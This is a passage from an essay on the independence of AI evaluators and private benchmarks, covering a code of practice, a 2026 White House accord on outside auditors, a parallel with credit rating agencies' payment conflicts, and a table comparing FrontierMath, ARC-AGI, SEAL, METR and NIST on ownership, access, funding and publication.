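The code requires these evaluators to have relevant expertise, good information security and an agreement to protect commercial secrets. The developer still chooses the evaluator, and none of these conditions limits how much it may pay them. The code's provisions on models already on the market are more useful to custodians. Signatories agree to give some independent evaluators free access, and not to train on the inputs or outputs of their tests without express permission. In 2024, Epoch AI had no such commitment on training in writing from OpenAI. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings responsibly.

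In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month to "monitor model safety", and they set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

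The accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is no penalty for missing the date. Much will depend on what the companies accept as an outside auditor. Scale AI is legally separate from Meta, for example, but hardly anyone would consider its audit of Meta independent. Even a fully independent auditor couldn't promise much yet. UK AISI thinks the science is too young for outside evaluations to certify that a model is safe.

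Reform has not removed the payment conflict at credit rating agencies. Since the 1970s, bond issuers have paid the agencies that rate their bonds. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 introduced yearly inspections by the Securities and Exchange Commission, stricter separation of ratings from sales, and reviews of an analyst's past ratings when the analyst leaves to work for a company they rated. The Senate had also voted for a board that would assign an agency to each new complex security, so that issuers couldn't shop for a generous one. The final law told the Commission to study the idea first, and the Commission never introduced such a system. Issuers still choose and pay most of their raters. AI developers are about to choose and pay their auditors in much the same way, but those auditors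 won't face similar inspections.

### Six questions for any private test set

Readers can compare custodians by asking who owns the questions, who has seen them, who pays, who runs the test, who may publish and who checks the work. The table applies these questions to five cases. The SEAL entry covers its original private leaderboards, and the NIST entry covers its face-recognition tests. NIST has the best answers on access and payment, while ARC Prize has the firmest rules on publication. All five are weakest on outside checks.

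| | FrontierMath | ARC-AGI | SEAL | METR's tasks | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the questions? | OpenAI, for the problems it commissioned | ARC Prize Foundation | Scale AI | METR | US government agencies |
| Who has seen them? | Epoch AI, the contributors, and OpenAI for most problems and solutions | The foundation and its contest host; semi-private tasks also reach developers' servers | Scale AI and its contractors; prompts also reach developers' servers | METR's staff; tasks also reach developers' servers, and METR publishes some | NIST and the agencies that supply the photographs |
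| Who pays? | Mainly OpenAI | Donors, including developers | Scale AI, which is 49% owned by Meta and sells data to developers | Donors; developers provide free model use | US government |
| Who runs the test? | Epoch AI; OpenAI can also run it | The foundation; Kaggle for the contest | Scale AI | METR | NIST, on its own computers |
| Who may publish? | Epoch AI, without OpenAI's approval | The foundation, within 30 days | Scale AI | METR, though OpenAI could have blocked some conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol | NIST |
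| Who checks the work? | Epoch AI itself; OpenAI can check the problems it has | An academic panel, which reviews methods but not every result | Scale AI, which planned to add outside reviewers | METR; outsiders can check published tasks | NIST; outsiders can't inspect the photographs |
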